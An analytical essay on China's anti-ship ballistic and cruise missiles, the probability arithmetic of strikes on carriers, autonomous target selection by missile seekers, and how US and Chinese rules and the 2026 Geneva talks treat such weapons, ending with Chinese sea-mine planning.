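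In December 2025 the Pentagon disclosed that China had fielded the DF-27, a missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km and an anti-ship variant. *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* (Erickson, 2025) draws this from a chart in the department's annual report to Congress. A year earlier the Pentagon had written only that the missile "may have" such options. The maximum range covers Hawaii, Alaska and part of the continental United States. "Fielded" means that units have the missile, but it does not show that they could hit a ship with it 8,000 km away.

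China has also put a weapon of this kind on ships. In December 2025 official media released film of the destroyer *Wuxi* launching a YJ-20, a missile that travels at more than five times the speed of sound and comes down almost vertically. It is probably the same weapon that Western analysts had called the YJ-21 since seeing a launch in 2022, according to TWZ's *China Fires YJ-20 Hypersonic Anti-Ship Missile From Smaller Destroyer*. Taiwan News reports an estimate that at least 45 Chinese warships could eventually carry such missiles.

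| Missile | Launched from | Estimated range |
|---|---|---|
| DF-21D | Trucks | More than 1,500 km |
| DF-26 | Trucks | About 3,000–5,500 km (the American figure for its class) |
| DF-27 | Land | 5,000–8,000 km |
| YJ-20 | Destroyers | 1,500–2,000 km |

Marine Insight's *China Conducts First Confirmed Sea Launch Of YJ-20 Hypersonic Missile* cites analysts for the YJ-20 figure. A destroyer can get closer to the target than a truck can, which shortens the missile's flight and gives the target less time to move. But an enemy can sink a destroyer without bombing the Chinese mainland, so the ship-launched missile lacks one of the land-based missile's main advantages.

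### One strike, step by step

Suppose a satellite detects a carrier 4,000 km from a DF-26 unit. Analysts identify the ship, staff pass on its position, a commander gives the order and the crew fires, all within ten minutes, which would be fast. The missile then flies for about 20 minutes.

The naval blogger steeljawscribe (2007), in *Shashou Jiang*, used the same flight time to show why an ordinary warhead would miss. At 25 knots a carrier covers about eight nautical miles in 20 minutes. (Twenty minutes is too long for the DF-21D, which would need only about ten to fly 1,500 km, but it is about right for the DF-26 at this distance.)

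In this example the satellite's position is 30 minutes old when the warhead arrives. If the ship can steam at speed *v* in any direction for a time *t*, it can be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*, and the area of uncertainty is π(*vt*)². At 30 knots, or 55.6 km/h, the circle grows like this:

| Age of the position | Radius | Area of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.6 km | 67 km² |
| 10 minutes | 9.3 km | 270 km² |
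| 20 minutes | 18.5 km | 1,080 km² |
| 30 minutes | 27.8 km | 2,400 km² |
| 60 minutes | 55.6 km | 9,700 km² |

The area where the carrier could be grows with the square of the time since it was located, so a position six times as old leaves 36 times as much sea to search. A carrier's flight deck covers about 0.02 km², so a warhead falling at random into the 30-minute circle would have about one chance in 120,000 of hitting it. With a five-minute-old position the chance would still be only about one in 3,400, so the warhead needs a seeker in either case.

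The full circle somewhat overstates the attacker's problem, because big ships don't move at random. Researchers from the missile force's engineering college and equipment department published a model for predicting a carrier group's movements, and thought that accuracy to within kilometres over "tens of minutes" would be enough. Another Chinese researcher suggested attacking while the carrier is launching aircraft or taking on supplies, which limits its freedom to turn. Both ideas work best if the captain doesn't know that a missile is coming. Once the Americans detect the launch, the captain has every reason to manoeuvre unpredictably.

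The strike can fail before launch if no satellite is passing overhead, if a suspected carrier turns out to be a tanker, or if the sighting report is delayed in a queue. It can fail in flight if the missile never receives an updated position for the ship. During descent, the air around a very fast warhead turns into a hot, electrically charged gas that can interfere with guidance and communications. According to Erickson's 2025 article, such weapons may slow down somewhat near the end of their flight to reduce this effect. The seeker then has to find the ship and ignore any decoys while the escorts shoot at the warhead, and a hit still has to do enough damage to matter.

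In one Chinese model of terminal guidance, which steers the warhead in the last part of its flight, the circular error probable was about 12 metres, meaning that half the warheads would land within 12 metres of the aim point. The researchers got that figure under the most ideal conditions, which a carrier group at war would try to prevent.

### Multiplying the steps

Erickson and Yang found that Chinese analysts broadly agreed that an anti-ship ballistic missile faces five problems: detecting the ship, tracking it, getting through its defences, hitting it while it moves, and causing enough damage. The probabilities of success at each step multiply, as they do for the kill chain. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody outside the two militaries knows the real ones, and they again assume that failures are independent.

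If each of the five links works 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If reliability drops to 80% per link, the attack succeeds only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A defender can therefore nearly halve the attacker's chances by making every link somewhat less reliable, without completely defeating any of them.

Firing more missiles has limited benefit because all the missiles in a salvo depend on the same detection and the same track. If each link again has a 0.8 probability of working, detection and tracking both work with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Each missile then has to get through, hit the ship and damage it, which has a probability of 0.8³, or 0.51. The chance that at least one of four missiles succeeds is 0.64 × (1 − 0.49⁴), or about 60%. Ten missiles raise it to just under 64%, and a hundred would do no better, because in the other 36% of cases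 detection or tracking has failed and the whole salvo misses.

So an attacker with plenty of missiles gains most by improving the information those missiles share. It can do this by adding sensors and connecting them better, or it can instead build a missile that can work with poor information.

### Why the missile may have to search for itself

An update sent to the missile five minutes before impact would cut the area of uncertainty from 2,400 km² to 67 km². If the update arrives late or jamming blocks it, the missile has only the carrier's old position and must search the larger area itself for the attack to succeed.

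This is a stronger reason for autonomy than general enthusiasm for AI. The PLA may want a person to choose every target and still need a weapon that can find and hit the target after contact is lost. In the example above, suppose a seeker that can search more sea raises the tracking link's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.95, because the missile can work from an older position report. The ceiling on a large salvo's chance of success then rises from 64% to 76% without new satellites.

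By 2009, some Chinese engineers had proposed switching the seeker on at a higher altitude so that it could scan a larger area of sea.

But a seeker that scans more sea also detects more ships. Suppose, again only for illustration, that there is one other large ship for every 500 km². The 67 km² circle would usually contain none, while the 2,400 km² circle would contain about five, besides the carrier's own escorts. Erickson and Yang remark that a search for the biggest radar reflection tends to find the largest ship, which will usually be a carrier. However, the largest container ships are longer than any carrier, so this method could pick out the wrong ship.

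Losing a signal is therefore enough to make a missile select its own target instead of homing on a chosen ship, even if nobody at the launch site changes a setting.

### A decision made on old information

The commander's last real decision is whether to launch. In the example, the commander bases it on a position that is ten minutes old, and the missile arrives 20 minutes later. In those 20 minutes, the two governments may agree to a ceasefire, an analyst may realise that the "carrier" is a tanker, or the carrier may turn for home, as the attacker wanted.

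A ballistic missile cannot circle while its crew reconsiders, or return once launched. In principle, the crew could order the warhead to steer into empty sea or destroy itself. But the order would have to travel over a link like the one that carries position updates, so jamming that forces the missile to find the carrier on its own would also block the order. Designers also have a reason to leave out an abort command, because the enemy could imitate it.

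Human supervision in the last seconds of flight isn't realistic, even with a perfect data link. Erickson and Yang cite re-entry speeds of Mach 10 to 12. At 3 km a second, a warhead falls the last 50 km in about 17 seconds, and slowing down for the seeker adds only a little time. That is too short for an officer to review what the seeker has found and make a sound decision to overrule it. The Pentagon's rule about breaking off or requesting further input is reasonable for a drone but would be hard to apply here.

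Old information also makes the textbook's warning shots unreliable. A salvo meant to land 10 km ahead of a carrier works as a warning only if the launch crew knows the carrier's position to within much less than 10 km. If the position is 30 minutes old, the salvo could land ahead of the ships, behind them or among them. A seeker working normally would increase the danger by steering the missile towards the ship.

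A moving carrier is harder to hit at longer range. A missile flying 8,000 km takes nearly half an hour to arrive, so even if the carrier's exact position were known at launch, it could by then be anywhere within a circle of more than 2,000 km². The DF-27 therefore has a greater need than the DF-21D for updates in flight, or for the ability to hit the carrier without them.

### Tests in the desert

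Most of the public evidence about accuracy comes from the deserts of western China. *Ships of the Desert* (Lewis, 2014) publicised the work of Allen Thomson, a former intelligence analyst who had found two or three areas with apparent targets for anti-ship missiles, all of which became visible in 2013. In November 2021, satellite images showed an outline of an American carrier and at least two destroyers in the Taklamakan Desert in Xinjiang. A ship-sized target sat nearby on rails six metres apart, according to Reuters' *China builds mockups of US Navy ships* (2021).

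Drawing on pictures obtained by the *Telegraph* and published in July 2026, The Maritime Executive's *China's Newest Target-Practice "Ship" Looks Exactly Like a U.S. Destroyer* (2026) describes heavy damage to the ship on rails. It also describes several impacts, including a large crater, at a model of three destroyers in a port that resembles the American base at Yokosuka, Japan. China has built a detailed three-dimensional copy of a destroyer at the site too, with a gun, radar and exhaust stacks. Asia Times' *China's desert mock-up rehearses a US warship's death at sea* gives its length as 155 metres.

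This is better evidence than the report that circulated in Russian media. In *Китайские ракеты поразили полномасштабные копии эсминца и авианосца США*, Моисеев (2026) wrote that missiles had hit full-size copies of a carrier and a destroyer in late June, but he relied on satellite photographs from a social media channel and did not know which weapon had made the holes. The Maritime Executive's account confirms that China has fired at ship targets on the range, but not the June date or the hit on the carrier. The damage it describes could have happened at any time since 2021.

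InternetUA's *Китай побудував в пустелі копії кораблів США і атакує їх ракетами* (2026) reports that Damien Symon, who analysed the pictures for the *Telegraph*, thinks the strikes show a real long-range capability because the missiles were launched from many kilometres away. Symon is right that these were more than short-range demonstrations. The position of the holes shows that a missile can fly a long way and accurately hit a ship-shaped target.

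A fixed target in the desert lacks most of what makes a carrier hard to hit. Its position is never out of date, so the missile has no area to search. The engineers know it is the right target, and it has no escorts to defend it. As far as anyone can tell from a photograph, nothing was jamming the seeker. Sand also reflects radar differently from a rough sea. Even hitting the target in every test would settle only one of the five links. If hitting the ship were certain and the other four links each still had an 80% chance of working, the whole attack would succeed 41% of the time instead of 33%.

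The target on rails better approximates a moving carrier, but the attacker knows in advance where it can go, and the pictures do not show whether it was moving when the missile arrived. Some of the other targets may have tested whether the seeker could pick out a ship from other objects. H. I. Sutton, a naval analyst quoted in CCAS's *China Developing Hypersonic Capability to Target U.S. Navy Warships*, described metal plates that represented ships and other shapes that served as distractions, possibly to train guidance systems.

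The desert is quite a realistic test for strikes on ships in port, however, because a destroyer tied up at a pier has an area of uncertainty of zero. Chan reported in *Satellite images suggest China practising missile strikes* that practice had moved from carrier-sized targets to smaller ships and naval bases, as one would expect of a force that wants to hit ships before they sail. Thomas Shugart, an American analyst, interprets the sites partly as a message to Japan that it would be involved in a war. All the mock-ups stand in the open, where any satellite company can photograph them.

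### Tests at sea

A test at sea could answer more of these questions, but China has published little detail. In 2013 Erickson judged that the DF-21D had passed a variety of flight tests but had probably not yet had a fully integrated test over water, perhaps because a failure would have been embarrassing. Its ability to hit a moving ship in the open ocean was unproven. He also doubted that China's sensors and headquarters could track a carrier in real time during a war, because several services and departments controlled the sensors and had to combine their data.

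More recent footage, from December 2025, shows a YJ-20 launch that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described as a "finalization test", the last trial before a weapon goes into production. Chomsky, in *China releases first footage of YJ-20 hypersonic anti-ship missile launch*, adds that the missile reportedly struck and disabled its target at an undisclosed distance. Outsiders can conclude that the missile works, but they can't tell much about whether it would work against a carrier group, because they don't know the distance or whether the target was moving, defended or broadcasting its position.

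The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) judges that Chinese forces from three regional commands probably practised simulated strikes on foreign ships in December 2024. Such an exercise would test the staffs and communications that tests on a missile range do not, although a simulated enemy does not resist as a real one would.

### The sceptics' case and the replies

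Some of the sharpest criticism came from China, where Huo Fei and Luo Shiwei argued in 2008 in *Modern Ships*, a magazine of the state shipbuilding industry, that these missiles might work against a minor power but not against the United States. The warhead must slow down to use its radar, which makes it easier to intercept. Firing many at once would help, but the Aegis defence system on American escorts is designed to counter such salvos. An attack big enough to succeed would also be so escalatory that nobody would dare order it: "apply great force, and the first harm is done to the self."

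Erickson and Yang don't find the physics of the speed objection persuasive, and Erickson notes in a later article that such warheads remain hypersonic even after slowing. The objection about escalation is harder to dismiss, and better engineering does not address it.

Institutional interest affects both sides of this debate. Erickson and Yang found no pessimistic technical articles from the missile force, which would control the weapon. Most of the doubters had ties to the navy or the shipbuilders, who stood to lose money to it. Naval aviation researchers claimed that ballistic missiles could get through a fleet's defences 95% of the time. Their claim is notable because it goes against their own service's interest, but it is a calculation, not a test result.

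American planners have several ways to break the chain. The U.S. Naval Institute's *On the Verge of a Game-Changer* (2009), a shorter article by Erickson and Yang, lists decoys, obscurants (clouds of material that hide a ship from sensors) and electronic countermeasures against both the distant sensors that find the carrier and the missile's own seeker. The salvo arithmetic suggests that the best option is to spoil the targeting information the missiles share, because a false position can waste the whole salvo, while an interceptor stops one warhead.

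The usual Chinese response is to saturate the defences. *中國沙漠模擬美艦靶場 瞄準遠程打擊航艦戰鬥群* (林, 2026) summarises a recent paper by researchers at China's National University of Defence Technology, who propose attacking carrier groups from as far as 3,000 km away. Coordinated salvos would exhaust the defenders' radar capacity, interceptors or ability to make correct decisions. Submarines would first use hypersonic missiles to ambush the destroyers guarding the approaches.

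A coordinated salvo could well overwhelm the interceptors, since a ship carries a limited number and cannot easily reload at sea. It is less effective against decoys and false positions. Proponents of saturation seldom mention that coordination also causes delay. Missiles from trucks, ships and submarines have different flight times, so some crews must wait for others if all the missiles are to arrive together, and the carrier keeps moving while they wait. Unless the crews keep receiving updates on the carrier's location, a better-coordinated salvo may be aimed at an older position.

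The United States could also attack the sensors and launchers. But many of them are in mainland China, and bombing them would escalate the war much more than shooting down missiles at sea. Mobile launchers are also hard to find. American commanders would have to choose, possibly within hours of the first shot, between facing another salvo and widening the conflict to prevent it.

American carriers can also stay out of range. Chen's *PLA scientists propose a plan to destroy US carrier groups* describes the United States quietly moving its most valuable forces back from the Asian coast to places such as Guam. That reduces the danger but also limits what the carriers can do, because their fighters can reach only about 1,000 km without refuelling. An analyst in the *Kanwa Asian Defense Review* called this effect a "coercive quarantine", in which the missiles keep carriers out of the fight over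 Taiwan even if they cannot always hit them. On that view, the DF-21D did not have to be accurate to be worth buying, as long as the risk of a hit deterred American commanders.

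## Anti-ship missiles that choose their own target

A cruise missile flies under power all the way to its target, like a small aircraft. Most are much slower than a ballistic warhead, which gives the ship more time to move. But a cruise missile can search for the ship, and several can share what they find. Navies were already using both abilities in the 1980s, though nobody called them AI then.

### The Granit and its legend

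The Soviet Union built the P-700 Granit to sink American carriers. The missile entered service in 1983. It weighs about seven tonnes, flies faster than sound and can reach a ship more than 500 km away. Each submarine of the *Kursk*'s class carried 24. The Soviet navy planned to fire them in salvos and to find the carriers partly by satellite, including radar satellites powered by small nuclear reactors.

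The Granit is famous for how its missiles reportedly cooperate after launch. According to Russian naval writers and the missile's makers, one missile leads by climbing and searching with its radar while the others stay low and silent. The leader sends what it finds to the others. The missiles then rank the ships, assign most of the group to the carrier and divide the rest among the escorts. If the defenders shoot the leader down, another missile climbs and takes over.

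The basic arrangement is plausible because of the earth's curvature. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect the upper parts of a large ship at about 40 km, while one at 5,000 metres can do so at about 300 km. A single high-flying missile can therefore find targets for the whole group, and only that missile reveals its position.

The cleverer claims, that the missiles recognise classes of ship and share them out by importance, have much less behind them. They come largely from people with an interest in the missile's reputation, and no navy has ever fired a Granit at a defended carrier group. A crude rule such as "attack the biggest echo near the middle" would also produce much of the behaviour in the story, with no recognition of ship types at all. (The satellite system was called Legenda, which has not helped.)

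The Granit could also carry a nuclear warhead. With one, the choice of ship matters less because a near miss would be enough, whereas a conventional warhead has to hit the carrier itself.

### The Tomahawk that went looking for ships

From the early 1980s, the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, a missile best known for hitting buildings. It could fly about 460 km, far beyond the horizon of the ship that fired it, in around half an hour. The crew aimed it at the enemy ship's estimated position. If the target had moved, the missile flew a search pattern, using its own radar and a receiver that picked up other ships' radars, until it found something to attack.

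The Navy withdrew this version in the mid-1990s without having used it in combat, partly because the Soviet fleet it was meant to fight was rusting in port. The 1991 Gulf War had also created demand for Tomahawks that hit targets on land, and the Navy converted anti-ship missiles for that purpose.

The other reason was doubt about which ship the missile would hit. Its sensors had only a limited ability to tell a Soviet cruiser from a merchant ship, and during its flight the cruiser could leave the area and a merchant ship could enter it. Officers might have accepted that risk in the middle of the Atlantic during a world war. It was much harder to accept in the Persian Gulf, which was full of tankers and fishing boats.

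The end of the Soviet threat alone would probably have been enough to retire the missile, so its withdrawal does not prove that the Navy rejected autonomous weapons on principle. But the doubts were real and influenced later designs. The Navy's newer anti-ship Tomahawk has a data link so that people can send it the target's updated position during flight.

### LRASM and the three ships

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began developing the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) with the Navy in 2009. Its designers wanted it to find its target with less help from satellites, data links and GPS, all of which China would try to jam. American bombers have carried it since 2018 and Navy fighters since 2019.

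In August 2013 a bomber released a test missile off southern California. The missile followed a planned route for the first part of its flight and then switched to its own guidance. It hit its intended target, an uncrewed vessel about 80 metres long that was one of three ships in the area.

Some press reports described this as a missile deciding for itself which of three ships to attack. The Pentagon called the weapon semi-autonomous because people had already chosen the target. Both descriptions fit what an observer would have seen. If the crew had designated one ship and the missile recognised it, the missile did not select a target in the directive's sense, although it had to reject two other ships without human help.

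Before launch, people choose the target, give the missile its expected location and plan the route. They also have to supply a description of the ship, or select one from a library, so that the missile can recognise it. How closely a ship must match that description, and what the missile does when nothing matches it well, are classified. These details matter more than what the missile is called, because a person still controls the choice of target if the missile doesn't attack when it can't find the designated destroyer, but the software makes that choice if the missile moves on to the next best match.

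Chinese firms advertise similar abilities. In November 2025 a private Beijing company, Lingkong Tianxing, unveiled the YKJ-1000, a hypersonic missile with a range of 500 to 1,300 km and "automatic target identification", according to Mandal and Udoshi in *Chinese firm develops new hypersonic missile*. China Daily (2025) adds that an "intelligent" version that can make decisions with AI and work in a swarm is under development. The company's film uses animation to show the missile locking on to a carrier group. The real footage shows only a launch and a hit on a desert range, which is very little evidence that the missile can recognise a carrier.

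### The Gao study

"Research on the effectiveness of anti-ship missile swarm operation under distributed confrontation" (Chen's translation) is the most detailed recent Chinese proposal for a swarm, and the source of the 3,000 km attack plan outlined in the previous section. The journal *Tactical Missile Technology* published it on 25 May 2026. Its lead author, Gao Tianyun, is an associate professor at the National University of Defence Technology's College of International Studies in Nanjing.

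"Distributed confrontation" refers to the American idea of Distributed Maritime Operations. Observatorio Global UDLAP, based at a Mexican university, explains that the fleet spreads out over hundreds of kilometres. The carriers stay back, and smaller, more expendable ships go forward as a shield against missiles.

Gao's team proposes an attack in stages. After submarines ambush the forward destroyers, a mixed "firepower package" attacks from several directions. Asia Times (2026) lists cheap decoy drones, low-cost cruise missiles and stealthy subsonic missiles that skim the waves. As with the Granit, a scout missile leads the swarm and relays data to the low-flying missiles behind it, which adjust if the defenders shoot it down. The plan uses more missiles than a Granit salvo, and cheaper ones.

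The paper also assumes that China can build ships and missiles in quantities that a deindustrialised United States can't match, and argues that a plan that uses missiles freely therefore favours China.

Asia Times gives no success rate, number of missiles or estimate of losses, so its account is evidence of what Chinese researchers are thinking, but not of whether the attack would work. The account describes one journal paper from a college of international studies, which should not be mistaken for a PLA war plan.

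Distance is the obvious difficulty. A subsonic missile flying at 900 km/h would need more than three hours to cover 3,000 km, during which a carrier can travel 100 nautical miles. Either the launchers must move much closer, or the missiles must receive updates on the fleet's position in flight. A leader missile can search for the carrier over the last few hundred kilometres, but not across the whole western Pacific. Jonathan Caverley, an analyst cited by Asia Times, points out that the sensors for such a strike are largely satellites, which an enemy can attack.

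### Why many missiles need to divide their targets

The previous section's reason for autonomy, a lost signal, applies even to a single missile. The second reason arises only when there are many missiles, and it holds even if the target positions are up to date.

Missiles can saturate a carrier's defenses by arriving faster than its escorts can engage them. The figures in this example are invented, and real escorts defend in several layers. Suppose the escorts first detect wave-skimming missiles 30 km away. At 900 km/h, the missiles cover that distance in two minutes. If the escorts can begin one engagement every ten seconds, they get 12, and suppose 80% of those succeed. If 12 missiles arrive together, an average of 2.4 get through. If 24 arrive together, the escorts still get only 12 engagements, and 14.4 missiles get through, six times as many. If the 24 come in two separate waves of 12,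 only 4.8 get through. An attacker therefore wants the missiles to arrive together, which means that all their targets must be chosen at about the same time.

Suppose 12 missiles approach a carrier and five escorts. If each missile independently picks a ship at random, there is an 11% chance that none picks the carrier, since (5/6)¹² is about 0.11. If every missile picks the biggest ship, none attacks the escorts, which keep shooting.

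An officer could assign two missiles to each ship before launch. But if the defenders shoot down six of the 12 at random, there is a 23% chance that both of the carrier's missiles are among them. If the six survivors can reassign targets among themselves, one of them can always attack the carrier.

Reassigning targets by hand would be very hard. A missile that detects the ships at 40 km hits them 160 seconds later. In that time, an officer a thousand kilometres away would have to collect reports from several missiles, work out which contacts are the same ship, assign the targets and get the orders back through jamming. A good staff with a clean link might manage this once, but not every time the defenders shot down a missile.

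An attacker who cares mainly about the carrier can get most of the benefit of letting missiles divide the targets among themselves by assigning more missiles to the carrier at the start, with some waste. If the officer assigns four instead of two, the chance of losing them all falls from 23% to 3%. Letting the missiles choose helps most when missiles are scarce, when the attacker wants to hit many ships at once, or when nobody knows the formation in advance. Scattering the American fleet is meant to create that last condition.

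Missiles that share a target picture can also all make the same mistake. Suppose each missile has a 10% chance of mistaking another ship for the carrier. If 12 missiles select targets independently, there is a 72% chance that at least one attacks the wrong ship, but usually only one or two do. If all 12 follow a leader, the chance of a mistake falls to 10%, but a mistake sends all 12 at the wrong ship. The average number of missiles that go astray is 1.2 in both cases. The captain of a neutral ship might believe that one missile was an accident, but 12 would look deliberate.

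### Forty ships and one carrier

The 10% chance of a mistake was a convenient assumption. The real chance depends heavily on how many other ships are nearby, more than people tend to think.

Suppose a missile searches an area containing 40 large ships, one of which is the carrier. Its software correctly flags a carrier 95% of the time and wrongly flags any other ship 2% of the time. The 39 other ships would produce an expected 39 × 0.02 = 0.78 false alarms, compared with 0.95 correct ones, so only about 55% of alarms would be for the carrier (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.78)).

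The missile attacks only one ship, so the chance of a wrong attack is slightly different. If it picks at random among the ships it has flagged, it attacks the carrier about 66% of the time and another ship about 32% of the time. It flags nothing in the remaining 2% of cases.

Reducing the number of ships helps a great deal, even if the software stays the same:

| Large ships in the search area | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are the carrier |
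|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.78 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 98% |

A fresh position shrinks the area the missile has to search, which leaves fewer ships to tell apart. Prior tracking can also reduce the number of candidates. If an aircraft has followed the carrier since it left port, analysts can rule out the ships that were somewhere else yesterday, and the missile may have to tell apart only two candidates in an area that holds 40. Better software can achieve as much, but with 40 ships present, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.2% to match what the original software achieves with five.

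An order to attack "any carrier in this box" is most dangerous when the carrier has already left. None of the 40 ships in the box is then the target, but there is a 55% chance that the missile mistakes at least one of them for a carrier. The officer who gives the order may have no way of knowing that the carrier has gone.

The arithmetic treats errors as random, which makes the missile look better than it is. Missiles running the same software may all mistake the same long, flat-decked ship for a carrier, every time. The enemy will also try to raise the 2% with decoys. Asia Times summarises a plan by Jordan Spector, an author in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, to surround American carriers with layers of uncrewed vessels that jam incoming missiles and carry extra interceptors. These vessels would also give a missile more ships to choose from.

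### What the Pentagon's directive catches

The Department of Defense directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve most of them twice, before formal development and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against saturation attacks are exempt, as long as they don't target people. A ship's defensive gun may therefore be exempt, but a missile that searches for ships to attack would need approval.

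Whether the missiles in this section count as autonomous under the directive depends almost entirely on the term "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla. A weapon that only prioritises targets an operator has already selected remains semi-autonomous. If an operator had selected a carrier group, a swarm could therefore divide the ships among its missiles without becoming autonomous.

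| Weapon | What people choose before launch | Where it would fall under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Granit | Probably a group of ships that a satellite or aircraft has found | Semi-autonomous against that group, autonomous if it may attack another |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | A ship and its estimated position | Semi-autonomous on paper, harder to defend once it searches busy water |
| LRASM | A particular ship or group | Semi-autonomous, according to the Pentagon |
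| Gao's swarm | Apparently a carrier group scattered over hundreds of kilometres | Unclear |

How the directive applies to the swarm is unclear because it seems to have been written for a compact formation of ships. An admiral would consider ships spread over hundreds of kilometres, with merchant traffic between them, a "particular flotilla", but a missile's seeker could hardly identify them as one.

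The definition covers any missile sent to find a class of ship, but it is weaker on missiles that end up choosing their own target by accident. The directive calls for operators' procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker detects only the selected targets, but with 40 ships in view, even the maximum can be very low. The directive defines "failure" broadly enough to include jamming and decoys, and calls for an "acceptable" level of unintended engagements without setting one.

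The judgements in the table are based on the directive's January 2023 wording, which is due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. CSIS wants the new version to treat the whole AI-assisted kill chain as a weapon system, while Just Security prefers to tighten the existing definitions.

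The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* is meant to speed up the military's use of AI. Freedberg (2026) reports in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that the memorandum also revokes restrictions from the Biden years. But in the sentence on the directive, the White House calls for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command and does not order the Pentagon to drop the definition or the reviews.

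In June the Senate Armed Services Committee took a somewhat different approach, approving a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems would need a way for people to intervene or stop them, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses, which would be useful for judging false-alarm rates. The committee also urged the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the office that would test them faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

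### What China's list catches

China takes another approach. In a paper for the United Nations talks in July 2022, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five traits:

1. It is lethal.
2. It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
3. Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
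5. It learns from its surroundings and develops beyond what people expected.

The list only makes sense if a weapon must have all five traits, since the first alone would cover every rifle. Read that way, it covers none of the missiles discussed here. LRASM is lethal and may be impossible to stop late in its flight, but it is designed to distinguish between ships, and no public account suggests that it learns new abilities in flight. The same goes for Gao's swarm. Even a missile that attacked the wrong ship a third of the time would fall outside the definition, because it was designed to hit the right one.

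The termination trait is the most interesting one for long-range strikes because the American definition has no equivalent. Under the directive, a weapon that people can override is still autonomous, but the Chinese list doesn't class a weapon as unacceptable if people can stop it. A designer could therefore satisfy the list by adding an abort command, even if the enemy would probably jam that command in a real war.

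Under China's scheme, acceptable weapons must always stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Few long-range missiles could meet these requirements in wartime, so the missiles that matter most for an attack on a carrier are neither acceptable nor unacceptable under the scheme.

The five traits date from China's 2018 position, so the 2022 paper would ban much the same weapons, but it adds a category of acceptable ones. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argued in August 2026 that China and the United States are both abandoning efforts to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare, though China's efforts had been limited to begin with.

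### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of arms. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Supporters of a ban hoped the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026, would open negotiations on a binding protocol.

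The members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it will be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for such rules, followed the drafting closely. Over the final two days, "protocol" became "instrument", a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared, and at about half past three on Saturday morning "negotiate" became "elaborate".

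JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition, but the details in Løvold's account suggest that Russia was more responsible. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and refused the word "negotiate" on the last, reportedly because its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States helped weaken the text, but Løvold describes no point at which it alone stopped an agreement that Russia would have accepted. The account does not mention China, which had no need to object because Russia was already doing so.

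Løvold concludes that states wanting rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. No state could veto a treaty written there, but it would bind only the states that joined. Russia, the United States and China, whose navies and researchers supplied all four examples here, could stay out.

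## Sea mines and uncrewed submarines

A sea mine attacks with no human decision at the moment of attack. The crew that laid it may have gone home weeks earlier, and it explodes when a passing ship sets it off. Navies have lived with this for well over a century, so mines offer a long record of what happens when people leave the last step to a device. Chinese naval writers call the mine an assassin's mace. (The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to mines.)

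### The Naval War College study

In *Chinese Mine Warfare*, a study for the U.S. Naval War College, Erickson, Goldstein and Murray (2009) pieced together an account of China's mine programme from PLA newspapers, shipbuilding magazines, military textbooks and engineering papers. They report that some Chinese sources, including the navy, apply the term *shashoujian* to mines. They use the term themselves because mines are easy to hide. A mine is small enough to store in a shed, so foreign intelligence services have more trouble counting mines than submarines.

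Secrecy also makes the stockpile hard to measure. Published estimates ranged from 50,000 to 100,000 mines, and the study advises considerable caution about them. *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) still gives 100,000 as the upper figure 17 years later, which suggests that outsiders have learned little more.

According to one Chinese article, China has 30,000 iron-hulled fishing trawlers that can each carry ten mines. Together they could carry 300,000, three times the highest estimate of China's stock. Warships and bombers can also lay mines, but Chinese analysts seem to prefer submarines for mining enemy ports because they can do it unseen.

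The study concludes that China could already blockade Taiwan by relying heavily on mines, and dismisses as obsolete another article that judged the threat exaggerated. It presents very strong evidence that the PLA takes mines seriously, including dozens of reported exercises by submarines, aircraft and fishing militias. But most of this evidence comes from the PLA's own press, and exercises cannot show how fast a determined enemy would clear the mines. Chinese interest in mines has continued since, as the Quincy Institute's *Chinese naval strategists see the value in sea mines* (2020) describes.

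Chinese writers on sea mines often cite February 1991, when Iraqi mines damaged two American warships, the assault ship *Tripoli* and the cruiser *Princeton*. A year later Fu Jinzhu, a prolific Chinese specialist, concluded that mines are among the most effective means a weak country has against a strong one. Fu thought the Iraqis had used them badly. They laid "only" 1,100, planned poorly, relied on simple moored mines and could not lay any from the air, so a competent navy could do much more damage.

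That is reasonable, but both ships survived and Iraq lost the war. In 2003 Iraq laid about 90 mines, which caused no coalition casualties. Fu called that year's clearance a qualified success but noted that it found only six mines in the first 36 hours.

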